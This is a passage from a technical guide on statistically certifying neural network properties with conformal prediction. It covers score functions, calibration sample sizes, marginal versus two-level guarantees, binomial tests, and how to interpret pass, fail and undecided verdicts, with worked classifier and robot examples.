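(if f₁ ≥ 0 then f₂ < 0) and (if f₂ ≥ 0 then f₁ < 0).

The margin of "f₁ ≥ 0" is f₁, and the margin of "f₂ < 0" is −f₂. By the last row of the table, the left-hand implication has margin max(−f₁, −f₂). The right-hand one has the same margin, because it forbids the same thing, both outputs being at or above zero. The "and" therefore changes nothing, and the score simplifies to

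R(x) = min(f₁(x), f₂(x)).

Outputs of 3 and −0.2 score −0.2 and satisfy the requirement. Outputs of 3 and 0.1 score 0.1 and break it.

Outputs of −3 and −4 score −4, although the nearest forbidden pair, (0, 0), is 5 away, and this kind of gap is typical. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) cites a theorem that a margin built from these rules never overstates the distance to a change of verdict, provided the basic conditions use signed distances. The margin may understate that distance, so any error is cautious.

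Adding margins instead of taking the minimum can hide a failure. If A holds with a margin of 5 and B fails by 1, the sum is 4, which looks like success. A sum of violations avoids this problem as long as satisfied conditions count as zero, because they then cannot offset failures. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores a vehicle's trajectory by its total violation over all time steps. But if safe steps count as zero, the sum cannot distinguish a trajectory that barely stays safe from one that is never in danger, since both score zero.

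A compound score also needs fewer calibration samples than separate scores. The analyst could certify the nine digit comparisons separately and combine them with the union bound, which Hashemi and colleagues state among their background results. Under this bound, the probability that all the properties hold is at least 1 minus the sum of their failure probabilities. Keeping that sum at 0.05 would require δ = 0.05/9 for each comparison, and the smallest usable calibration set would then have 179 samples, compared with 19 when the maximum is used as a single score.

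### Errors, largest outputs and slopes

When the property concerns a correct answer y, the score compares the two. For the requirement that the prediction lies within ε of the answer,

R(x, y) = ‖f(x) − y‖ − ε.

Lindemann and colleagues apply this idea to the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. The filter is optimal for linear systems with normally distributed noise, but real systems rarely meet these conditions. Lindemann and colleagues score each recorded run by its largest estimation error over T time steps, so the threshold bounds the error at every step of a new run, whether or not the conditions hold. They warn that the steps with the largest errors may dominate this score.

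To study the largest value of a single output, the analyst uses the output itself as the score, R(x) = f(x). Lindemann and colleagues suggest taking the smallest δ that gives a finite threshold, 1/(K + 1), instead of fixing δ in advance. The threshold is then the largest output in the calibration set. With K = 999, the next output will exceed it with probability at most 0.1%. The threshold does not estimate the true maximum, which can be far higher, as it is for the sum of 784 inputs.

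Lipschitz constants need samples of pairs. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) describes several ways to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, the smallest one that is valid throughout X. The most general way is to sample pairs of nearby points and compute the ratio of output change to input change for each:

R(x, x′) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

For a conformal bound, the analyst draws K independent pairs of inputs, or 2K inputs in total. Comparing every input with every other would give many more ratios, but ratios that share an input depend on each other and are not exchangeable with the ratio of a fresh pair.

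The resulting threshold bounds the ratio for a new random pair, and it can be far below the Lipschitz constant. For example, the function g from the previous section has a Lipschitz constant of 2 if we measure input changes by the largest change in any coordinate. But g is zero on almost all of its 784-dimensional box, so we would almost certainly get a ratio of 0 for every pair in a test of any feasible size.

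The literature sometimes conflates these two claims. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a theorem that, given N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/β) samples, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the distribution violates the estimate. For ε = β = 0.05, 60 samples are enough. The paper then concludes that with enough data the estimate will be close to the true Lipschitz constant. But g shows that the estimate can be completely wrong even when the violating fraction is negligible.

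Getting close to the true constant takes many more samples. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that an estimate from N uniform samples misses the constant by more than a tolerance τ. The bound is 3 exp(−Nκτ²ⁿ⁻¹), where n is the number of inputs and κ is a constant that depends on n. Keeping the bound at the same value with a tolerance ten times smaller requires 1,000 times as many samples for n = 2 and 10¹⁹ times as many for n = 10.

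Extrapolating from samples does not remove the difficulty. The CLEVER method, described in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), samples the network's gradients and fits an extreme value distribution to them. The survey repeats Ian Goodfellow's objection that the result is only a statistical approximation and therefore unsound as a bound. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) also notes that such estimates converge to the true constant only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that a finite sample supports a statement with limited confidence.

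### What the size of the score adds

The score could be 1 if a sample violates the property and −1 otherwise. Then C, the ℓ-th smallest of the K scores, would be −1 exactly when at least ℓ samples satisfy the property. A graded score that is negative exactly when the property holds gives C < 0 under the same condition, so both scores lead to the same verdict on the same samples.

When each score is pass or fail, the data reduce to a count of successes, which statisticians have long analyzed with binomial proportion confidence intervals. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) points out that many safety certification tasks have this form. It argues that training-conditional conformal prediction, the variant behind the two-level guarantee, does not provide valid safety guarantees for them.

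A graded score shows how close the outputs come to a violation. Suppose two digit classifiers both pass on all nineteen samples, one with C = −1.4 and the other with C = −0.001. Rounding on different hardware might shift the gaps between logits by 0.01, which could change the label of an image scoring −0.001 but not of one scoring −1.4 or less. A graded score is also useful after a failure. If the score is the signed distance and C = 0.3, a new output lies within 0.3 of Y with probability at least 1 − δ, which may be good enough for the application. Larger proofs that use the network as one component also need a number rather than a pass-or-fail result.

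Lindemann and colleagues add that a large margin indicates robustness to changes in the input, but the margin is measured in the output space. If the margin is a signed distance of m and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the input can move by up to m/L without the output leaving Y. A network with a large L can therefore have a large margin and still tolerate very little change in its input.

Margins also depend on scale. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no label but makes the reported margin ten times as large, so comparing the margins of two networks is meaningless unless their outputs are on the same scale. The verdict depends only on how many calibration scores are negative, so replacing h with any other function with the same sign leaves it unchanged.

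When a property mixes units, the quantities within a single score can have different scales. Suppose a network's predicted speed must stay below 30 m/s and its predicted temperature below 90 °C. The margin is min(30 − speed, 90 − temperature), so a value of 2 could mean either 2 m/s or 2 °C. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) describes this limitation and recommends dividing each quantity by a known operating bound. The margin then becomes min((30 − speed)/30, (90 − temperature)/90), and a value of 0.1 means that both quantities are at least 10% below their limits. The analyst must get the bounds from a source other than the calibration samples.

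The way a formula is written can also affect its margin. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) formalises dangerous traffic situations, including violations of a safe distance between vehicles. Its original formula for such a violation correctly identified when one occurred, but the margin did not vary consistently with the distance between the vehicles, so it was a poor measure of danger. The proposed replacement has the same sign as the original in every case, and its margin varies more consistently with distance.

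### The unicycle example

Lindemann and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on the robot from the previous section. A small feedforward network predicts the robot's position ten time steps ahead from four inputs: the two coordinates of its starting position, its heading and its speed. The robot follows unicycle dynamics, so it moves in the direction it faces and can turn. The simulated robot keeps constant forward and turning speeds, and its position has normal noise with standard deviation 0.01.

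The inputs follow the distribution described earlier, with starting positions spread over the unit square. The heading has mean 0, and the speed is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, truncated to lie between 0 and 2. The survey lists two such truncated normals, which makes five random quantities for four inputs, and does not explain the extra one. Anyone reproducing the example would have to settle this and the length of a time step. With steps of one time unit, a robot moving straight ahead at speed 1 would end near (10.5, 0.5), at the edge of the safe set.

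That safe set is a disc of radius 3 around the point (13.5, 0.5), which the survey bases on prior knowledge of the robot. The score is

R(x) = h(f(x)), with h(z) = (z₁ − 13.5)² + (z₂ − 0.5)² − 3².

For instance, a predicted position of (12, 1.5) scores 2.25 + 1 − 9 = −5.75 and lies inside the disc, while (16, 2.5) scores 6.25 + 4 − 9 = 1.25 and lies outside.

Lindemann and colleagues ran 500 experiments for each of three calibration sizes, with δ = 0.05. In each experiment, they drew a new calibration set, computed its threshold and checked whether the score of one new input was at or below the threshold.

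| Calibration samples K | Rank ℓ | Empirical coverage | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 0.962 | −0.51 |
| 500 | 476 | 0.964 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.96 | −0.81 |

If the scores have a continuous distribution, the theorem gives coverage of almost exactly 0.95 here. All three figures are close enough to that for chance to explain the difference over 500 experiments.

The mean threshold falls as the number of samples K grows, although the network and the distribution stay the same. This is probably because high scores are sparse. With 100 samples, the threshold is the fifth-largest score, which is sometimes far above the 95th percentile of the score distribution but rarely as far below it, and this raises the average. With 1,000 samples, the threshold is the fiftieth-largest score and varies much less.

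Since h is the squared distance from the centre minus 9, a mean threshold of −0.81 corresponds to a distance of √8.19 ≈ 2.86 from the centre, which is 0.14 units inside the edge of the disc, not 0.81. Using the signed distance to the edge as the score would have given a threshold of about −0.14 and the same verdict in every case.

The test certifies where the network's predictions fall, which may not be where the robot ends up, because the score does not include the robot's true position. A network that ignored its inputs and always predicted (13.5, 0.5) would get the best possible score, −9, on every sample, but would be useless as a predictor. Lindemann and colleagues conclude from the negative thresholds that the model "reasonably captures the reachable set" of the robot's dynamics, but the test cannot support this. The analyst would need recorded runs and a score such as the distance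 between the predicted and true positions. To check only whether the robot reaches the disc, the analyst can apply h directly to the recorded positions, without the network.

### Properties that do not fit

No choice of score can establish that a property holds for every input. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts guarantees from random samples, which always allow some violations, with violation-free guarantees, which require a Lipschitz constant for the function under test. In the deterministic version, the samples form a grid. If every point of X lies within distance r of a grid point, the score has Lipschitz constant L, and every grid point scores below −Lr, then no point of X can score above zero. This works well with two or three inputs, but with 784 inputs, a grid with just two values per input has 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

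Claims about exact maxima and exact Lipschitz constants are universal too. For example, "the maximum is 60" means that no input gives more than 60.

Some properties, such as whether a picture really shows a dog, cannot be scored from the classifier's answer alone. If people label the K calibration pictures, the property can be scored by comparing the classifier's answer with the human label.

Properties that contain a "for all" are harder to turn into a score. One example is robustness to every perturbation up to a given size, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) calls perhaps the most famous safety property. To estimate how often this holds for images drawn from D, an analyst would score each image by its largest label score over all allowed perturbations. Computing this for even one image is a full verification problem.

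One substitute for the exact score is the result of a gradient attack that searches for the worst perturbation. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) describes how Fischer and co-workers use such an attack when training networks to satisfy logical constraints. As a conformal score, the attack's result bounds how well the same attack will do on a new image, but a stronger attack might succeed where it fails. The other substitute is an upper bound on the worst score, which a deterministic verifier computes for each calibration image. A negative threshold then applies to every perturbation of a new random image, provided the verifier can handle the network. Under the minimum rule for "and", the worst margin of a compound property is the smallest of the worst margins of its parts, so the verifier can treat each rival label separately. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* reports that, of the interpretations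 it compares, only the one based on minimum and maximum allows this separation.

Statements about averages do not fit either. If a network's error is 0 on 96% of inputs and 1,000 on the rest, its average error is 40, but with a large calibration set the threshold at δ = 0.05 will almost always be 0.

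## Choosing the number of samples and computing the threshold

After fixing the distribution D and the score R, the analyst chooses the number of calibration samples K and the rank ℓ of the score that becomes the threshold C. Both choices depend on the miscoverage δ and on whether the guarantee should hold on average over calibration sets or for nearly every calibration set.

### The smallest usable sample

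The marginal guarantee uses the score with rank ℓ = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, which exists only if ℓ ≤ K. Since K is a whole number, that is the same as requiring (K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K. Collecting the terms in K gives the condition that Lindemann and colleagues also state:

K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

The minimum is therefore 19 samples for δ = 0.05, 99 for 0.01, 999 for 0.001 and 9,999 for 0.0001. At each minimum, ℓ = K, so the threshold is the largest calibration score.

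If a network takes a millisecond per forward pass, ten thousand passes take ten seconds. But a robustness property has its own input set X for every original image, so each image needs its own calibration. Certifying 200 images at δ = 0.0001 therefore takes at least two million passes. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verification tool NNV, lists this repeated calibration as the method's main computational burden.

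### Unlucky calibration sets

The marginal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, but the analyst has only one. The analyst therefore cares about the coverage of the threshold C computed from that set, which is the probability that a new score is at or below this particular C. Before the set is drawn, the coverage is random because C depends on the sample.

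Its distribution is easy to derive when the scores are continuous. Let F(r) be the probability that a score is at most r. Replacing every score R by F(R) keeps the order and turns the scores into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage of C is F(C), so it is the ℓ-th smallest of K uniform numbers. For that number to land near p, one of the K must fall near p, ℓ − 1 below it and K − ℓ above it, so the density is proportional to

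p^{ℓ−1} (1 − p)^{K−ℓ}.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and K + 1 − ℓ. It does not depend on the network or on D. Its mean is ℓ/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ by the choice of ℓ, and this bound is the marginal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean, and that the lower tail determines how often a calibration set is unfavourable.

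For K = 19 and δ = 0.05, the probability that the coverage falls below p is p¹⁹. The coverage is therefore below 95% for 38% of calibration sets, below 90% for 13.5% and below 80% for 1.4%. With K = 1,000, the rank is 951 and the standard deviation of the coverage is 0.7 percentage points, so the coverage is nearly always between 93% and 97%, but it is still below 95% for about 48% of calibration sets. As long as the analyst uses the marginal rank, adding samples reduces the size of the shortfall but not its frequency.

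Lindemann and colleagues suggest checking the Beta distribution of coverage by drawing many calibration sets, measuring the coverage of each threshold on J fresh inputs, and plotting a histogram. They use J = 500 in their robot example, which is too few for K = 1,000. Measuring a coverage of 95% on 500 inputs has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.7 points that the histogram should show. With J = 50,000, the standard error drops to 0.1 points.

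### Scores that tie

Network outputs often have ties. For example, if the score is the output of a ReLU in the last layer, a large share of the calibration scores may be exactly 0. Suppose 97% of inputs score 0 and the rest score higher. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, almost every calibration set gives C = 0, and the coverage is then exactly 97%. Without ties, the coverage would vary around 95% according to the Beta distribution.

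Any departure from the Beta distribution is in the safe direction. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the coverage stochastically dominates the Beta distribution, which means that for every level p, the coverage is at least as likely to reach p as it would be under the Beta distribution. The coverage follows the Beta distribution exactly if the scores are almost surely distinct. Angelopoulos and colleagues also treat the Beta distribution as a lower bound in the general case.

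Some papers remove ties instead. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) assumes continuous scores, which it notes can always be obtained by adding a little continuous noise. A verifier doesn't need to do this, because all the guarantees here hold with ties as long as the bound reads "at or below C", though they can fail if it reads "below C". In the ReLU example, no score lies below 0, so the probability that a new score is strictly below C = 0 is zero. VeriVITAL's general formula has "at or below", but its worked example uses a strict inequality, which is harmless only for scores without ties.

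### The two-level guarantee

People usually compute a certificate from one calibration set and then rely on it for many inputs. The two-level guarantee suits this use better because it ensures that the probability of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage below 1 − δ is at most β.

To find the right rank, let q be the smallest number that a score stays at or below with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage is too low exactly when C < q. Since C is the ℓ-th smallest score, this happens when at least ℓ of the K scores lie below q, or in other words when at most K − ℓ of them lie at or above q. If the scores are continuous, each lies at or above q with probability δ. The draws are independent, so the number that do is binomial, and an unlucky set has probability

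B(K − ℓ; K, δ) = Σ (K choose i) δⁱ (1 − δ)^{K−i}, summed over i = 0, …, K − ℓ.

The two-level guarantee holds if this is at most β. With ties, a score lies at or above q with probability δ or more, which can only make a small count less likely, so the same condition is enough. Vovk (2012) proved the result in this form in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and showed that the condition is also necessary for continuous scores. He traces the result to the statistical theory of tolerance regions, which Wilks worked on in 1941. By 1945, Scheffé and Tukey had removed the continuity assumption for the simplest regions. The derivation needs independent samples, not just exchangeable ones.

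When the threshold is the largest score, only the term i = 0 remains. The condition becomes (1 − δ)^K ≤ β, or

K ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ),

which is roughly ln(1/β)/δ for small δ.

| δ | Minimum K, marginal | Minimum K, two-level with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 46,050 |

At β = 0.01, the stronger guarantee requires between four and five times as many samples. K grows only logarithmically as β shrinks. At δ = 0.0001, lowering β from 0.01 to one in a million raises the minimum K from 46,050 to about 138,000. K is more sensitive to δ, and dividing δ by ten multiplies K by ten.

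The same formula makes it possible to check published settings. VeriVITAL gives the example of 100,000 samples, rank 99,999 and δ = 0.0001, with a stated confidence above 0.9995. Here K − ℓ = 1, so the set is unlucky if at most one score lands in a region where ten should land on average. The two terms are

0.9999^{100,000} ≈ 0.0000454 and 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^{99,999} ≈ 0.0004538.

They add up to 0.000499, so the confidence is 0.999501, just enough for the claim to be correct. The marginal formula would have given rank 99,991 for the same number of samples. With that rank, about 46% of calibration sets would give less than 99.99% coverage.

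Hashemi and colleagues also use the second-largest score. For most of their segmentation networks, they draw 8,000 samples at δ = 0.001 and report a confidence of 0.997, which matches the formula. For the network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, they draw 921 samples at δ = 0.01 and again report a confidence of 0.997. The formula gives 0.999, so the reported value understates the guarantee.

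A two-level guarantee also implies a marginal one. Even if a new score always exceeds the threshold C computed from an unlucky calibration set, its overall probability of exceeding C is at most β + δ.

### Hoeffding's shortcut

Many papers replace the binomial sum with a formula that can be solved by hand. Vovk gives one based on Hoeffding's inequality, and Lindemann and colleagues adopt it. It keeps the marginal recipe but raises the level from 1 − δ to

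1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the correction is 0.048 and the level becomes 0.998. The rank is then ⌈1,001 × 0.998⌉ = 999, the second-largest score. The binomial sum allows rank 966, because the probability that at most 34 scores land at or above q is just under 0.01. The threshold at rank 999 covers 99.8% of new scores on average, so it is far more cautious than the 95% bound the analyst reports. The probability of drawing a calibration set for which this threshold covers less than 95% of new scores is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

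Lindemann and colleagues give a second formula that works better for small δ. It adds √(2δ ln(1/β)/K) + 2 ln(1/β)/K to the level and leads to rank 982 in this example.

The loss grows quickly as δ shrinks, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare violations are. The correction must stay below δ, so K must exceed ln(1/β)/(2δ²). At β = 0.01, the smallest usable sample is 961 for δ = 0.05, compared with 90 using the binomial sum. For δ = 0.0001, it is about 230 million, compared with 46,050. Any statistics library can compute the binomial sum in one line, so there is little reason to use the Hoeffding shortcut outside of proofs.

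### More samples than the minimum

With the minimum K, a single high score sets the threshold, and a good network can easily fail. Suppose the property allows 5% of violations and the network violates it on 1% of inputs. With 90 samples all 90 scores have to be negative, which happens with probability 0.99⁹⁰, or 40%. A larger sample lets the analyst set some of the highest scores aside and still keep δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01:

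| Samples K | Rank ℓ | Scores allowed above C | Chance that C < 0 if 1% of inputs violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 40% |
| 165 | 163 | 2 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 966 | 34 | over 99.9% |

The table of minimums gives the fewest samples that could suffice, but the number to draw depends on how far below δ the true violation rate is likely to be. If the network violates the property on 4.5% of inputs, even 1,000 samples will usually fail to show that the rate is below 5%.

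### The binomial test underneath

Suppose the property is fixed in advance and the analyst only wants to know whether it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A sample counts as a failure if its score is zero or higher; let k be the number of failures among the K samples. The threshold C is negative exactly when k ≤ K − ℓ. If the true failure rate were δ or more, the probability of K − ℓ or fewer failures would be at most B(K − ℓ; K, δ), and the analyst chose ℓ to keep this bound at or below β. Checking whether C is negative is therefore the standard one-sided binomial test of whether the failure rate is below δ.

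The Clopper-Pearson interval turns the test into a bound. The analyst counts the failures k in K samples, rather than fixing the allowed number in advance, and finds the smallest ε for which B(k; K, ε) ≤ β. The violation rate is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β. For example, ten failures in 1,000 samples give an upper limit of about 2.0% at β = 0.01. Vovk notes that his result closely resembles this kind of bound, which machine learning researchers have long used to estimate a classifier's error from held-out data. His result uses roughly the expected number of errors in place of the observed number.

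Lin and Bansal (2023) use the same inequality in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* to certify sets of safe starting states for simulated vehicles. They count k unsafe states among N samples and bound the unsafe fraction by any ε with B(k; N, ε) ≤ β, which is the Clopper-Pearson bound and is valid.

Lin and Bansal also claim that the safe fraction follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, which is harder to defend. For a fixed set of states, the safe fraction is one unknown number, so it has no distribution. The Beta distribution describes the coverage of a threshold whose rank was set before sampling, but here the rank depends on the number of failures. In the earlier example of a property that holds on only 90% of inputs, all nineteen samples pass 13.5% of the time. When they do, the formula (N − k)/(N + 1), which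 Lin and Bansal give as a lower bound on the safe fraction, yields 95%. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* raises an objection to conformal safety guarantees that applies to this use of the Beta distribution, but not to the binomial bound with its explicit β.

For a pass-or-fail question, then, conformal prediction adds nothing to a standard binomial test. Its advantage is that it computes the threshold from the samples, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one beforehand. Suppose the 966th smallest of 1,000 scores for the digit classifier is −0.8. The analyst can then state, with 99% confidence, that on at least 95% of altered images the output for 7 leads every other output by at least 0.8. A binomial test could establish this too, but only if the analyst had chosen 0.8 before seeing the scores. An analyst who had chosen 1.5 would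 have failed the test, and one who had chosen 0.1 would have established a smaller lead than the samples support.

Computing the threshold C from the samples does not weaken the guarantee, provided the analyst fixes the rank before looking at the scores. With 34 scores above C, the conformal bound uses B(34; 1,000, 0.05), as does a binomial test with 34 failures at a preset threshold. An analyst who wants to pick the rank after seeing the scores needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, such as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Lindemann and colleagues describe. With probability at least 1 − β, the coverage of every possible threshold is at least the fraction of calibration scores at or below it, minus √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). The subtracted term is the same as in Hoeffding's shortcut, but the bound now also holds for a rank chosen after seeing the scores. For K = 1,000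 and β = 0.01, the analyst can claim 95% coverage from rank 998 upwards.

### The link to scenario optimization

Control engineers had derived the same binomial sum in a different way, through scenario optimization. This method seeks the design that minimizes an objective while satisfying a random constraint with probability at least 1 − ε. It draws N random instances of the constraint, optionally discards k of them, and solves the ordinary optimization problem with the rest. A theorem then bounds the probability that the solution violates a new random instance of the constraint.

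Lin and Bansal show that split conformal prediction is a special case with a single decision variable g. The problem is to make g as small as possible while a new score satisfies R ≤ g with probability at least 1 − ε. The reduction has four steps:

1. Each calibration score Rᵢ supplies one constraint, Rᵢ ≤ g.
2. Discard the constraints from the k = ⌊(K + 1)δ⌋ − 1 largest scores. For K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this removes 49.
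3. The smallest g that satisfies the rest is the largest remaining score. Its rank is K − k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, so g is the conformal threshold C.
4. A theorem by Campi and Garatti on discarded constraints, applied to one variable, says that g has coverage at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − β whenever B(k; K, ε) ≤ β.

The Beta distribution function can be written as a binomial sum, so step 4 gives the same information as the Beta distribution of the coverage.

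Lin and Bansal believed their proof was the first to connect the two fields in this way. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) make a similar claim for their own proof in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, which also covers the opposite direction. They use the marginal conformal guarantee to recover a known bound on the average violation probability of a scenario program. The bound is (r + d)/(m + 1) for a program with d decision variables and r discarded samples out of m. With d = 1, m = K and r = K − ℓ, it equals 1 − ℓ/(K + 1), which is the average miscoverage of the conformal threshold.

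Their general formula also shows how many more calibration samples are needed to fit more than one number. For the class of programs they study, the sum runs up to r + d − 1, so each additional variable has the same effect as discarding another sample. At δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, a program with ten variables and no discarded samples needs about 370 samples, compared with 90 for a single threshold.

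The equivalence does not reduce the number of samples required. A follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the conformal interpretation to general sample-and-discard procedures. It describes the benefit as mainly interpretive, in that discarded samples count as exceptions the guarantee already allows.

### The procedure

The steps below use the two-level guarantee, with the digit classifier as the example.

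1. Fix the distribution D, the score R, the miscoverage δ and the probability β of an unlucky calibration set. For the digit classifier, take δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01.
2. Choose K from the time available for forward passes, and check that it reaches the minimum ln β / ln(1 − δ). Here the minimum is 90, and the analyst can afford 1,000.
3. Find the smallest rank ℓ for which B(K − ℓ; K, δ) ≤ β. In Python's SciPy library the left-hand side is `binom.cdf(K - l, K, delta)`. The result here is ℓ = 966. For a marginal guarantee, use ℓ = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ instead, which gives 951.
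4. Draw K independent inputs from D that have played no part in building the network or the score. Run the network on each and compute the scores.
5. Sort the scores in increasing order and take the ℓ-th as C, counting tied scores separately.
6. Report C together with K, ℓ, δ and β, and say which of the two guarantees applies.

The order of the steps matters because an analyst who dislikes the result of step 5 and draws a new batch adds another chance of getting an unlucky set. After ten independent attempts at β = 0.01, the chance of at least one unlucky set is nearly 10%. Anyone who expects to need several attempts should divide β among them in step 1. With ten attempts at β = 0.001 each, the minimum in step 2 rises only from 90 to 135 samples per attempt.

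## Reading the result: pass, fail or undecided

Calibration produces K scores and a threshold C. If the score is negative for outputs that have the property and positive for outputs that violate it, the signs determine whether the verdict is pass, fail or undecided.

### The three verdicts

The network passes if the threshold C is negative. A new output then has the property with probability at least 1 − δ, in the marginal or two-level sense the analyst chose beforehand. Lindemann and colleagues point out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a threshold of zero or more does not by itself mean the network fails. To test for failure, they reverse the sign of the score and calibrate again. If the threshold of the reversed scores −R(x) is negative, a new output violates the property with probability at least 1 − δ, and the network fails. If neither threshold is negative, the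 result is undecided.

This sets a high bar for failure. At δ = 0.05, a network that breaks the property on half of all inputs is almost always undecided, although it is plainly unfit for use. The number of violations in the batch says more, because a binomial test can also show that the violation rate is above δ. For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05, β = 0.01 and rank 966:

| Violations among 1,000 samples | Conformal verdict | Supported with 99% confidence |
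|---|---|---|
| 0–34 | pass | violation rate below 5% |
| 35–67 | undecided | neither side of 5% |
| 68–965 | undecided | violation rate above 5% |
| 966–1,000 | fail | violation rate above 95% |

With 80 violations, the analyst should send the network back. With 40, the batch may have been too small or unlucky, since a network with a true violation rate of 3% produces more than 34 violations in about 20% of batches. A larger new batch could show whether the network passes or fails, if the analyst reserved part of β for a second attempt.

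The reversed test also needs a score whose positive values imply a violation. The margin "probability of 7 minus 0.5" does not meet this requirement, because 7 can be the most probable digit with a probability of only 0.3. If this happened for every sample, the reversed test would return "fail" for a network that never changes the label.

Hashemi and colleagues use similar verdicts for each pixel of a segmented image. They compute an interval for every class's logit at that pixel. If one class's interval lies entirely above the others, the pixel is robust when that class is the original label and non-robust when it is not. If no interval does, the pixel is unknown. They define unknown pixels as those whose label changes under some perturbations but not others. However, intervals can also overlap because the bounds are loose, so some pixels reported as unknown may be robust.

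### Counterexamples found during a pass

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, 2018) explains that a single sampled input that violates the property proves that the property does not hold for every input, while finding no violation gives only a statistical estimate.

If the threshold is the 966th smallest of 1,000 sample scores, a network can pass even though up to 34 samples violate the property. If the threshold is the largest score, a pass means that no sample violated the property, but it doesn't show that the property holds for every input.

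A report should give both results. Suppose ten of 1,000 altered images change the digit's label. The analyst could write:

> With 99% confidence, at most 2.0% of images drawn from D change the label. The property does not hold for every image in X, because ten of the 1,000 sampled images changed the label. The ten images are attached.

The 2.0% is the Clopper-Pearson limit for ten violations. It implies the pass at δ = 0.05, so reporting both the limit and the pass does not increase the probability of error.

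*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) separates three questions: whether a constraint holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation, and how often an average user meets one. The ten images show that the constraint does not hold. The batch also shows that an attacker who samples blindly from D needs about 100 tries to find a violation, but a gradient attack may need far fewer. If D describes the inputs that users supply, the 2.0% limit bounds how often an average user meets a violation.

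### What a marginal pass means

Lindemann and colleagues state the marginal guarantee as an implication:

Prob(C < 0 implies f(x) ∈ Y) ≥ 1 − δ.

The implication is true whenever C ≥ 0, whatever the network does. The guarantee therefore bounds only the joint probability that the network passes and the new input violates the property.

With K = 19 and δ = 0.05, a network that violates the property on a fraction v of inputs passes with probability (1 − v)¹⁹. For v = 0.1, this is 13.5%, as in the earlier digit example. The probability that the network passes and then violates the property on a new random input is v(1 − v)¹⁹, which is at most 1.9% for any v.

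Suppose a company tests 1,000 networks that all violate the property on 10% of inputs. About 135 of them pass. Users of those that pass see violations on 10% of inputs, twice the δ on the certificate, yet the marginal guarantee holds for every network tested.

A bound that applied specifically to the networks that pass would be a form of selection-conditional coverage, which *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) treats as a separate goal from marginal coverage. A stricter level does not guarantee it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) shows that intervals still lack conditional coverage after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability among the tests.

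The two-level guarantee helps by making bad networks unlikely to pass in the first place. The table gives the probability of a pass at δ = 0.05, with β = 0.01 for the two-level tests:

| True violation rate | K = 19, marginal | K = 90, two-level | K = 1,000, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 38% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.008% | practically 0 |

With K = 90, the test would pass an average of 0.08 of the company's 1,000 bad networks, instead of 135. But β is not the share of bad networks among those that pass. That share also depends on how many good networks were among the candidates. If all 1,000 networks had a violation rate of 5.1%, about nine would pass, and all nine would be over the limit. The company can reduce the problem by testing those nine again on fresh batches, and on average about 0.08 would pass again.

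β limits wrong passes only because the test starts from the hypothesis that the violation rate is too high and needs evidence to reject it. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the network is robust up to a tolerated violation rate ε. The significance level then limits the probability of rejecting a good network, and wrong passes need a separate limit. The paper's method lets the user control both errors. Without the second limit, a test with 19 samples, ε = 0.05 and a significance level of 1% would reject a network only after five violations. It would accept a network that fails on 10% of inputs with probability 96%.

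### Errors that invalidate a certificate

The following mistakes can all produce a negative threshold that looks like any other, even when the input distribution has not shifted.

#### Reused calibration samples

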